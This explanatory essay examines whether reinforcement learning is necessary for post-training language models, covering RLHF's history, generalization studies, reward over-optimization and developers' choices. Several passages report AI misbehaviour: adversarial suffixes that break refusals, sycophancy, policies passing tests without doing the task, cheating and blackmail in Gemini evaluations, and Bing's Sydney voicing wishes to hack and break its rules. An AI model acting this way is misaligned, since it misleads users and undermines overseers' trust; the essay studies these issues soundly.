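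Best-of-16 did better than PPO on both kinds of summary and worse on all the instruction sets. The reward model was reliable for the summaries: it matched people's choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news. A reward model can therefore provide some of the benefit on unfamiliar inputs without any reinforcement learning. As in OpenAI's early experiments, the SFT models were also not trained on the human comparisons.

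A better-known claim about generalization comes from tasks with checkable answers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. One was GeneralPoints, a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, and as 11, 12 and 13 afterward. The other was street navigation, where "left" and "right" replaced compass directions.

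The contrast was greatest on a text version of the navigation task. Under the changed rule, the starting model chose the right action 80.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the original rule raised this to 91.8%, and SFT cut it to 1.3%. Reinforcement learning also improved how well the model recognized cards in images. However, Chu and colleagues needed to use SFT before reinforcement learning to make the model's output format stable.

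A later paper, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), traces this failure largely to "frozen prompts" in the supervised data. If every training example comes with the same instructions, a model can learn to ignore them, and it will then miss a change in the rules. When the researchers varied the instructions and included worked reasoning in the answers, SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on their decision-making tasks.

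*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports a similar reversal with a carefully mixed dataset and as many sampled answers as reinforcement learning had used. It attributes this to the mixture covering more of the uncommon ways to solve a problem. By contrast, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning has an advantage in models that process images, and proposes filtering the supervised data to close the gap.

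These results suggest that reinforcement learning has a practical advantage over SFT, because the model produces suitable examples almost automatically, whereas for SFT somebody has to assemble them. But the experiments used games, navigation and problems with right answers, so we can't tell from them how well an assistant would cope with a strange request for advice.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on a new task often damages older abilities. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or reinforcement learning (RL) that rewarded correct answers. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained with RL kept more of their earlier abilities.

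The researchers found that forgetting depended on how far the policy had moved from the original, measured by the KL divergence on the new task. Many policies can solve the same task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original because it samples from the current policy, while SFT moves the policy towards whatever the demonstrations contain.

The researchers illustrated this with a small image classifier that had to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Of the many correct ways to do this, they calculated which required the smallest change. A classifier trained with SFT on labels chosen to match it forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage came from the examples it trained on rather than from the reward itself.

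This finding also comes from tasks with checkable answers. In the InstructGPT experiment, PPO on human preferences caused more forgetting than SFT. A learned reward can keep pushing the policy away from its starting point long after the answers stop improving.

### Less varied answers

Kirk and colleagues also sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 texts to measure how much the summaries varied. The PPO model's summaries of the same text were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Its summaries of different texts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that it tended to write in one style whatever the text. Best-of-16 also used a reward model but did not make summaries of different texts more alike, so optimization with PPO probably contributed to that effect.

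A stronger KL penalty reduced both quality and variety, even though it keeps the policy close to the more varied SFT model. The researchers found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, but their measures work best on short texts, and instruction-following answers are usually longer.

SFT also affects variety, as the observations about text-davinci-002 suggested. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that supervised and reward-based training differ in how they affect the variety of next-token predictions and of whole answers. Some of the loss of variety can be avoided. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version of RLHF that encourages novelty. On Reddit summaries, this version increased average output diversity over ordinary PPO by 18.30% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama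 model and by 14.41% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can also make a model's answers less varied, which *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines as a form of overtraining. This is a problem for a user who wants ten different ideas for a story, but a user who asks for a dosage would prefer the same answer every time.

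### Where expressed values come from

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked when the stances in models' answers changed during post-training. They asked the models 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", on 11 contested topics and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The models largely took their positions from the supervised data, even though the people who made the datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political opinions. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, increased its neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca instead increased neutral answers by only one point and supportive ones by 15. Of the relevant examples, 72.3%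 in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their models on the UltraFeedback preference dataset with PPO, DPO and SimPO. The table shows how much the share of supportive answers rose, in percentage points.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Immigration | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Climate change | 20 | 1 | 27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is fair for abortion, but a 27-point shift is not small next to the 38 points from supervised training. They attribute the generally weaker effect to the data, because the chosen and rejected answers in most pairs differed in style or length rather than in the position they took.

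To test this, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. With the supportive answer marked as preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO did not change it. With the opposing answer preferred, PPO lowered support by only two points. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. So preference training can change a model's expressed values, but in this experiment DPO, which does not use reinforcement learning, changed them most.

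### Refusals under attack

A model that refuses ordinary harmful requests may still comply when someone is determined to get round its refusals. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automatic search for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. With a separate search for each request, the attack succeeded on nearly all requests to Vicuna, which had been fine-tuned only to imitate ChatGPT's conversations, and on just over half of those to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

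The Llama model was harder to break, but Meta had given it safety demonstrations as well as rejection sampling and PPO. Vicuna's developers had done nothing comparable, so we can't credit the difference to reinforcement learning. The protection also wasn't strong, since a single string optimized over many requests broke Llama 2's refusals more than 80% of the time. LIMA had failed on some malicious prompts even without an automated attack. A fair test would attack two models with the same base model and safety data, only one of which had been trained with reinforcement learning.

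### When the reward is wrong

Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, any of which can take the result further from what people want. A labeler's choice approximates what would help the user, and the reward model's score approximates the labeler's choice. A policy trained heavily on the score can learn to exploit the errors in both.

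He had already measured one part of this with Leo Gao and Jacob Hilton in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, trained smaller reward models on the comparisons it labelled, and then optimized policies against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the scores from the large model rose at first and then fell.

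For reinforcement learning, the improvement in the large model's score roughly followed

R = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.4, for example, the true improvement would peak at 1.79 when the KL divergence reached about 20 nats. By about 148 nats all of it would be gone, and the policy would be no better than when it started. In the experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons postponed the decline. A KL penalty did not improve the true score available at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early.

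Best-of-n showed a similar rise and fall. Rafailov and other researchers reported in 2024 that DPO models also deteriorate as they move further from the reference model. Over-optimization is therefore a drawback of learning from imperfect preferences, whichever algorithm a developer uses. Reinforcement learning makes it easy to over-optimize because it can keep generating new answers to score.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, arises even when a reward model predicts people's choices well. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested. In human preference data, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but the model they studied was already sycophantic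 before that training began.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users. The company thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the reward that had limited flattery. Supervised data can also make a model too agreeable. Bhatia and colleagues connect Alpaca's many supportive answers with earlier findings that synthetic instruction data tends towards agreement.

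Verifiable rewards, such as whether code passes its tests, don't encourage flattery because they don't depend on a person's approval. But the tests can be incomplete, and a policy may learn to pass them without doing the task. Developers who use both kinds of reward therefore have to check conversations for flattery and code for solutions that only satisfy the tests.

### Memory, computation and tuning

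Cameron Wolfe, who writes about machine learning, explains in *REINFORCE* that PPO requires the developer to keep four copies of the language model in memory. In the 2022 recipe these are the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of four 7-billion-parameter models take up 56 gigabytes, and training needs additional memory. DPO needs two of these models, and SFT needs one.

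PPO also needs far more computation than supervised fine-tuning, as OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT showed. *RLHF Deciphered* lists unstable training among the main practical difficulties.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs less memory because it has no reward model and, with GRPO, no value function. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before each reward, so long runs like Alibaba's for Qwen3 take a lot of compute. That compute goes mainly to teaching the model to reason, so it should not be counted as compute needed to make answers polite.

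### What developers report in 2026

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models describes three broad kinds of post-training: training on synthetic documents about Claude, training to imitate an AI that behaves well, and reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it uses reinforcement learning both to improve performance and to reinforce the character it wants Claude to have. OpenAI described a similar process after withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, with supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers followed by reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources.

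Neither account shows how a model would have behaved without the last stage. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, comes closer. The team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's supervised data, with no further training, and compared them with the finished models, whose training included reinforcement learning.

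The tests covered harmful requests, harmless requests that looked harmful, moral dilemmas and 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users. In another test, the models had to speed up a program, and an automatic judge counted how often they cheated. The supervised and finished models were "remarkably similar" on these tests, although the team had expected reinforcement learning to matter more. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour.

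The team warns against applying this result to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini. One reader suggested in the comments that Google might be bad at reinforcement learning for safety, in which case removing it would change little. Another asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining alone, which the comparison can't show because it has no results for models without SFT. The tests also measured only safety, not how helpful or pleasant the models were.

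The supervised data may itself carry the effects of earlier reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), describes trying to remove bad behaviour by filtering out the model-written answers that displayed it. This often worked surprisingly poorly. The paper calls three of the supervised model's traits "hereditary": negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. If the answers came from earlier Gemini models that Google had trained with reinforcement learning, SFT may have passed on the effects of that training along with these traits.

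Google, Anthropic and OpenAI keep paying for reinforcement learning, so they evidently think it is worth the cost, but that doesn't mean it is irreplaceable. A company that already has the software and staff will keep a stage that makes its models slightly better, and it may need that stage for mathematics and programming even if other methods could produce the same conversational manner.

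## Why OpenAI and Anthropic chose reinforcement learning

The companies that still use reinforcement learning may do so because it works better than the alternatives, or because they are used to it. Economists call the second possibility path dependence, where an early choice persists because people have built tools, skills and habits around it, even if another choice would work just as well. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists keep because they have already learned it.

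To test for path dependence, let V_RL be what an assistant trained with reinforcement learning is worth to a company after training costs, and V_alt what one trained by the best alternative method is worth. Let S be the cost of switching, which includes new software, retrained staff and the risk of a bad release. A company already set up for reinforcement learning keeps it as long as

V_alt − V_RL < S

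A newcomer has no switching costs, so it should choose reinforcement learning only if it is worth more than the alternative. If the alternative is worth $2 million more but switching costs $5 million, an established company that already uses reinforcement learning keeps it, while the newcomer chooses the alternative. If reinforcement learning is worth more, both use it.

| Observation | Path dependence predicts | Real advantage predicts |
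|---|---|---|
| Newcomers with no ties to the first users | they choose the alternative | they choose reinforcement learning |
| A cheaper substitute appears | newcomers take it, established users don't | few developers take it |
| A developer has already given up reinforcement learning | it doesn't return | it returns |
| Controlled comparisons | no gap, or one in favour of the alternative | a gap in favour of reinforcement learning |

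Newcomers that adopted RLHF in the months after ChatGPT appeared may have copied a famous success without trying anything else, so their choice is weak evidence for either account.

### From simulated robots to language models

OpenAI began working on RLHF years before it sold an assistant. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and two colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, asked people to choose the better of two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train the robot or player to score well on it. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

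Reinforcement learning was a natural choice for teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, because hardly anyone could demonstrate one by controlling each joint, and the robot had to act many times in a row. OpenAI then brought the method to language, where there were more alternatives. People can write answers themselves, and a developer can easily sample 16 answers from a model and keep the best.

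Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recalls trying RLHF on language models in mid-2017 with help from Alec Radford, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about that time and in 2018 started a larger team to fine-tune language models. While colleagues were developing GPT-2, the team built a good deal of software for working with large models, then finished its first RLHF project in 2019.

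That project used PPO, OpenAI's default reinforcement learning algorithm, which John Schulman and colleagues there had published in 2017. PPO was readily available to OpenAI, but learning from preferences did not depend on it, since the robot and video game experiments had used other algorithms.

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, on summarizing Reddit posts, brought the method to a point where it "seemed to be production-ready". Some team members then began applying the method to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which produced InstructGPT. By then OpenAI had several years' experience with the method and working software for it.

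Amodei and Brown worked on both the 2017 and 2019 papers and helped found Anthropic in 2021, so Anthropic's choice of RLHF was not independent of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's researchers tried prompts and context distillation first, so habit alone doesn't explain the choice.

### A first step in a research programme

Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF concerned alignment and had little to do with making a better product. Since 2015, he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it to act in ways they would rate highly. He expected simple versions of this approach to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to respond.

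He was more interested in possible remedies. One was iterated amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them with tasks too hard to do alone. Another was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. These methods also have to learn from human judgements that are expensive to collect, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on such judgements was impractical. RLHF was a way to show that it could be done. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

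Given this aim, RLHF made more sense than imitation. People can only demonstrate tasks they can do, and Christiano wanted to know whether they could supervise systems that do things they can't. A company that cared only about its next product might well have started with demonstrations, and OpenAI's first InstructGPT model, deployed in early 2021, was fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

The later steps of the programme took longer than Christiano had planned. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and says he was wrong by a factor of about 100. RLHF therefore became part of a commercial product well before the research it was meant to prepare for had produced much.

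### What comparisons offered in 2022

RLHF was also attractive for practical reasons. Ranking a few answers usually takes less effort than writing a good one, and the model can generate the answers almost for free. Stiennon and colleagues said they did not collect more high-quality demonstrations because of the cost. Meta's experience with *Llama 2* is better evidence, because many of its researchers at first preferred supervised data, which gives feedback on every token. They came to find reinforcement learning highly effective, particularly for the money and time it took.

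A label that takes less time to produce is not always more useful. Suppose a labeler can rank six answers in the time it takes to write one. There are 720 possible rankings, so a ranking contains at most 9.5 bits of information. A 200-token demonstration contains about 200 bits if the model's loss on it averages one bit per token. But much of that information concerns the writer's choice of words, while all of the information in the ranking is about which answers are better.

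Because the model writes the answers, labelers also see mistakes that nobody would have thought to address in a demonstration, such as an answer that repeats its last paragraph. But they can only penalize the mistakes they notice.

All of these advantages come from preference data, and a developer can get them without reinforcement learning. DPO did not exist in 2022, but OpenAI already had two other ways to use the data. It had found in WebGPT that best-of-64 sampling beat PPO, and it used FeedME for its default models for most of that year.

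For most of a year, OpenAI served customers models trained with FeedME, a substitute for PPO, which is evidence that it did not use PPO purely out of habit. It then switched to PPO for text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, which suggests that its staff thought PPO was better. But they had spent years developing PPO, which may have biased them, and OpenAI never published a comparison of the two methods on the same data.

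Christiano also mentions that RLHF is cleaner than the "hacky" alternatives and lets developers change the reward function. For instance, a company that wants fewer refusals can adjust the reward and train again, whereas one that relies on demonstrations has to rewrite or reselect many of them. Rejection sampling offers the same convenience.

### Christiano and Habryka on ChatGPT

A long argument in January and February 2023 concerned how much reinforcement learning had contributed to ChatGPT. In his post, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and that imitation learning worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the most successful AI product so far.

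Christiano pointed out that the underlying models had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He considered the difference between the supervised text-davinci-002 and the PPO-trained text-davinci-003 real but modest. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI trained it to converse directly with ordinary users, made it easy to try, and released it to a public that didn't know how good language models had become. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues.

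Habryka doubted that anyone could have written suitable dialogues so easily. He argued that RLHF gives developers far more flexibility in what they train a model to do, and that supervised data would have been harder to produce and to control in detail. In particular, he thought it would have been harder to stop the model from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that the main problem with earlier chatbots was their much weaker base models. He also thought that supervised data gives finer control than RLHF, although he conceded that supervised fine-tuning gives worse results.

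Christiano bet correctly that OpenAI had also used supervised dialogues. According to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT, trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the company fine-tuned a model on these before applying PPO. So OpenAI must have had almost exactly the model the two men were arguing about, a ChatGPT trained on good dialogues but not yet on rewards. OpenAI has not published a comparison of that model with the finished one.

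Users' impressions can't replace that comparison. One participant in the discussion had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, with poor results, and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying. Text-davinci-002 had been available to customers for months without causing similar excitement, perhaps because it was worse at conversation or because OpenAI offered it mainly to developers.

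Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano was sure someone would have, and named Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman worked on reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, so Christiano thought he would probably have developed RLHF or something equally good. Schulman was also motivated by safety, so Habryka wasn't convinced. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organizations with no connection to Christiano's, and noted that before ChatGPT the only other AI company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

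Christiano thought that RLHF had a modest advantage but that developers would have adopted it anyway. Habryka thought that its advantage was large but that its adoption had depended on a few people. The case for path dependence, which neither man was making, combines parts of both views, that the advantage was modest and that adoption depended on a small group of people who happened to favour the method.

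### Bing's Sydney as a test

A few weeks into the argument, Habryka thought he had found a test in the chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023. Users soon discovered that the chatbot's internal name was Sydney. Fortune (2023) describes Sydney's long conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist for the New York Times. The chatbot's messages expressed fantasies about hacking computers and spreading misinformation, and a wish to break its rules. Later messages declared love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife.

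Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with supervised training on chat transcripts, the best technology available short of RLHF. If so, the contrast with ChatGPT showed how much RLHF improved a model's behavior. He called Sydney "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

His premise was a guess by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Gwern pointed out that Microsoft was in a great hurry after ChatGPT appeared, that fine-tuning is much simpler than RLHF, and that Microsoft never mentioned reinforcement learning in its own account of its safety work. Sydney's conversations also tended to get steadily stranger, as one would expect of a model that had only imitated good dialogues and so had no training in recovering from a bad turn.

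Later evidence supports parts of the guess but does not settle it:

- In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4, as Gwern had suspected.
- The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing a version of GPT-4 that had not had more training, because of the risk of inaccurate or bizarre answers. Its report did not specify what kind of training was missing.
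- On 1 March, Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft manager on the project, wrote that Bing's new conversation modes used, among other changes, "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". This shows that Microsoft was using RLHF by then, but not when it had started.
- The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of answers. The account leaves open whether they did so before or after Sydney's release, and Gwern suspects it was after.

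Gwern regards the guess as confirmed. A release with little or no RLHF does seem more likely, but "confirmed" is too strong because a published account names RLHF and leaves the dates unclear.

Even if Gwern is right, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in much more than its training method. It had a different base model and could search the web, where it found articles about its own behaviour. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) attributes the persona to a long and strange system prompt (the instructions placed before every conversation), and probably also to imperfect instruction-tuning and a badly chosen sampling method. Microsoft, quoted in the discussion under *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes matched the user's tone. One participant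 in that discussion suggested that Microsoft had used RLHF but had trained the model to play a badly chosen character.

The quality of the supervised training also matters. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither had been trained with RLHF. This suggests that the problem was Microsoft's poor supervised training rather than a limit of the method. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the cause, but he offered to bet that Bing's failures would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's if Microsoft relied on more supervised training alone.

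Nobody could settle that bet, because Microsoft changed several things at once. It limited the length of conversations and was using RLHF models by March. According to *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, after a few weeks users could no longer bring out the persona. This is consistent with Habryka's prediction, but the shorter conversations alone would have prevented many of the worst exchanges.

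The episode exposes a weakness in Christiano's evidence. He had relied on comparisons of models on ordinary tasks, and Gwern objected that these reveal little about what happens when hostile users get hold of a product. Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves the good answers only modestly but has a larger effect on how often bad ones occur. If so, both men could be partly right, and a company worried about its reputation might pay for reinforcement learning even if it barely changed win rates.

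### LaMDA, an assistant without reinforcement learning

Google's LaMDA is a clearer example of what a large company could do in 2022 without reinforcement learning. Google described it in January of that year, the same month OpenAI announced InstructGPT. Crowdworkers talked to the model and rated whether its replies were sensible, interesting and safe, among other qualities. Google then fine-tuned the model to write replies and to predict the ratings. In effect, LaMDA used best-of-n with itself as the reward model. It generated several possible replies to each user message, discarded those with a low predicted safety rating and returned the best of the rest.

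LaMDA could hold a conversation, and in June 2022 Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that it was sentient. But the public had little access to it that year because Google offered only limited demonstrations. In March 2023, Google released Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA, and many reviewers found it weaker than ChatGPT.

That reception is weak evidence about the training method. Bard used a different base model from ChatGPT's, a reduced version of LaMDA. The public had also been using ChatGPT for almost four months when Bard came out, and Google was more cautious than OpenAI about what it would let a chatbot do. To isolate the effect of the method, Google would have had to train LaMDA with PPO on the same ratings and show users both versions.

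LaMDA is more useful as evidence about who chose reinforcement learning. Google's researchers had the money, computing power and expertise to use it, but they chose supervised training with filtering. In September 2022 DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, described Sparrow, a dialogue model it had trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences. Irving, who had started OpenAI's language team, was one of Sparrow's senior authors. Within one corporate group, the team with a direct link to OpenAI's early work used RLHF and the other did not. Two teams are a very small sample, but this is the pattern we would expect from path dependence.

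### Who dropped reinforcement learning, and who came back

The sample is larger after 2022. The table shows what six developers did and whether each had a known link to the group behind the 2017 and 2019 papers.

| Developer | Link to the early group | Use of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | where most of it worked | PPO from the 2019 project on; still uses reinforcement learning |
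| Anthropic | founders | from 2022; still uses it |
| DeepMind | co-authors of the 2017 paper, later Irving | Sparrow in 2022; still uses it for Gemini |
| Meta | none known | PPO for Llama 2 in 2023, none for Llama 3 in 2024, online reinforcement learning for Llama 4 in 2025 |
| Allen Institute for AI | none known | DPO alone for Tulu 2 in 2023, verifiable rewards added in 2024 |
| DeepSeek | none known | GRPO from early 2024 on |

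After DPO appeared in 2023, mainly developers without ties to the early group adopted it in place of PPO. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that by 2024 open recipes had settled on SFT, DPO and verifiable rewards, while closed ones used many stages of RLHF. This fits path dependence, which predicts that established users will keep their existing method while newcomers adopt the substitute.

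Wealth could also explain the choice, without any appeal to habit. The established companies were among the richest, and they could afford PPO's extra computation and a steady supply of new comparisons. In controlled experiments PPO usually did a little better than DPO, and a small improvement is worth more to a company with millions of users than to a research institute. V_RL may therefore have been greater than V_alt for OpenAI and smaller for the Allen Institute, in which case each chose correctly. Meta doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was rich and had used PPO but still preferred DPO for Llama 3.

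Meta's later return to reinforcement learning is hard to explain by habit, because Meta had already done the work of moving away from it. According to its announcement, Meta trained Llama 4 with a short supervised stage, then online reinforcement learning on harder prompts, then a short DPO stage. DeepSeek, which has no known link to the early group, was using reinforcement learning before its reasoning model made the technique fashionable. Both cases suggest that reinforcement learning has a real advantage. But much of that advantage is in mathematics and programming, so they don't show that reinforcement learning was also necessary for conversation.

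If developers used reinforcement learning out of habit, they should also have kept their particular tools, but few of those have lasted. DeepSeek replaced PPO with GRPO, and verifiable rewards replaced the reward model for many tasks. Lambert and Timbers write that recipes changed more in the year to June 2026 than in the three years before. In their account, DeepSeek went from SFT followed by GRPO in December 2024 to distilling more than ten specialist models into one in April 2026. Developers who change their methods this quickly can't find it very hard to switch.

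The needs of organizations still influence the choice. Lambert and Timbers give three reasons for the spread of distillation from specialists. First, reinforcement learning on several skills in one run had become expensive and eventually improved some skills while making others worse. Second, researchers had learned how to make on-policy distillation work. Third, separate teams can each train a specialist in parallel, which makes the work easier to divide as a company grows. This third benefit is organizational and does not come from better answers. Distillation is far from universal. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 ends with a stage of reinforcement learning, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, goes through three in a row, for reasoning, agentic tasks and general behaviour.

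### Old tools for a new kind of reward

A company that has built an RLHF system already has most of what it needs to train with verifiable rewards. It can keep the software that samples answers and updates the policy, and change only the source of the scores.

The order of events suggests that developers' existing reinforcement learning software helped with later training. Lambert and Timbers list DeepSeek's V3, trained with SFT and GRPO, in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The Allen Institute trained models with PPO, to compare it with DPO, a few months before it introduced verifiable rewards in Tulu 3. But no developer has published how much time its older software saved. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, so companies still had to do a lot of new engineering.

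If the older systems did help, the companies that kept reinforcement learning after DPO appeared gained a benefit that win rates in 2023 could not have measured. Also, a company that already runs reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for mathematics and programming can add a preference reward to the same system with little extra work, so DPO's simplicity saves it less work than it would have saved a company with no reinforcement learning system in 2023.
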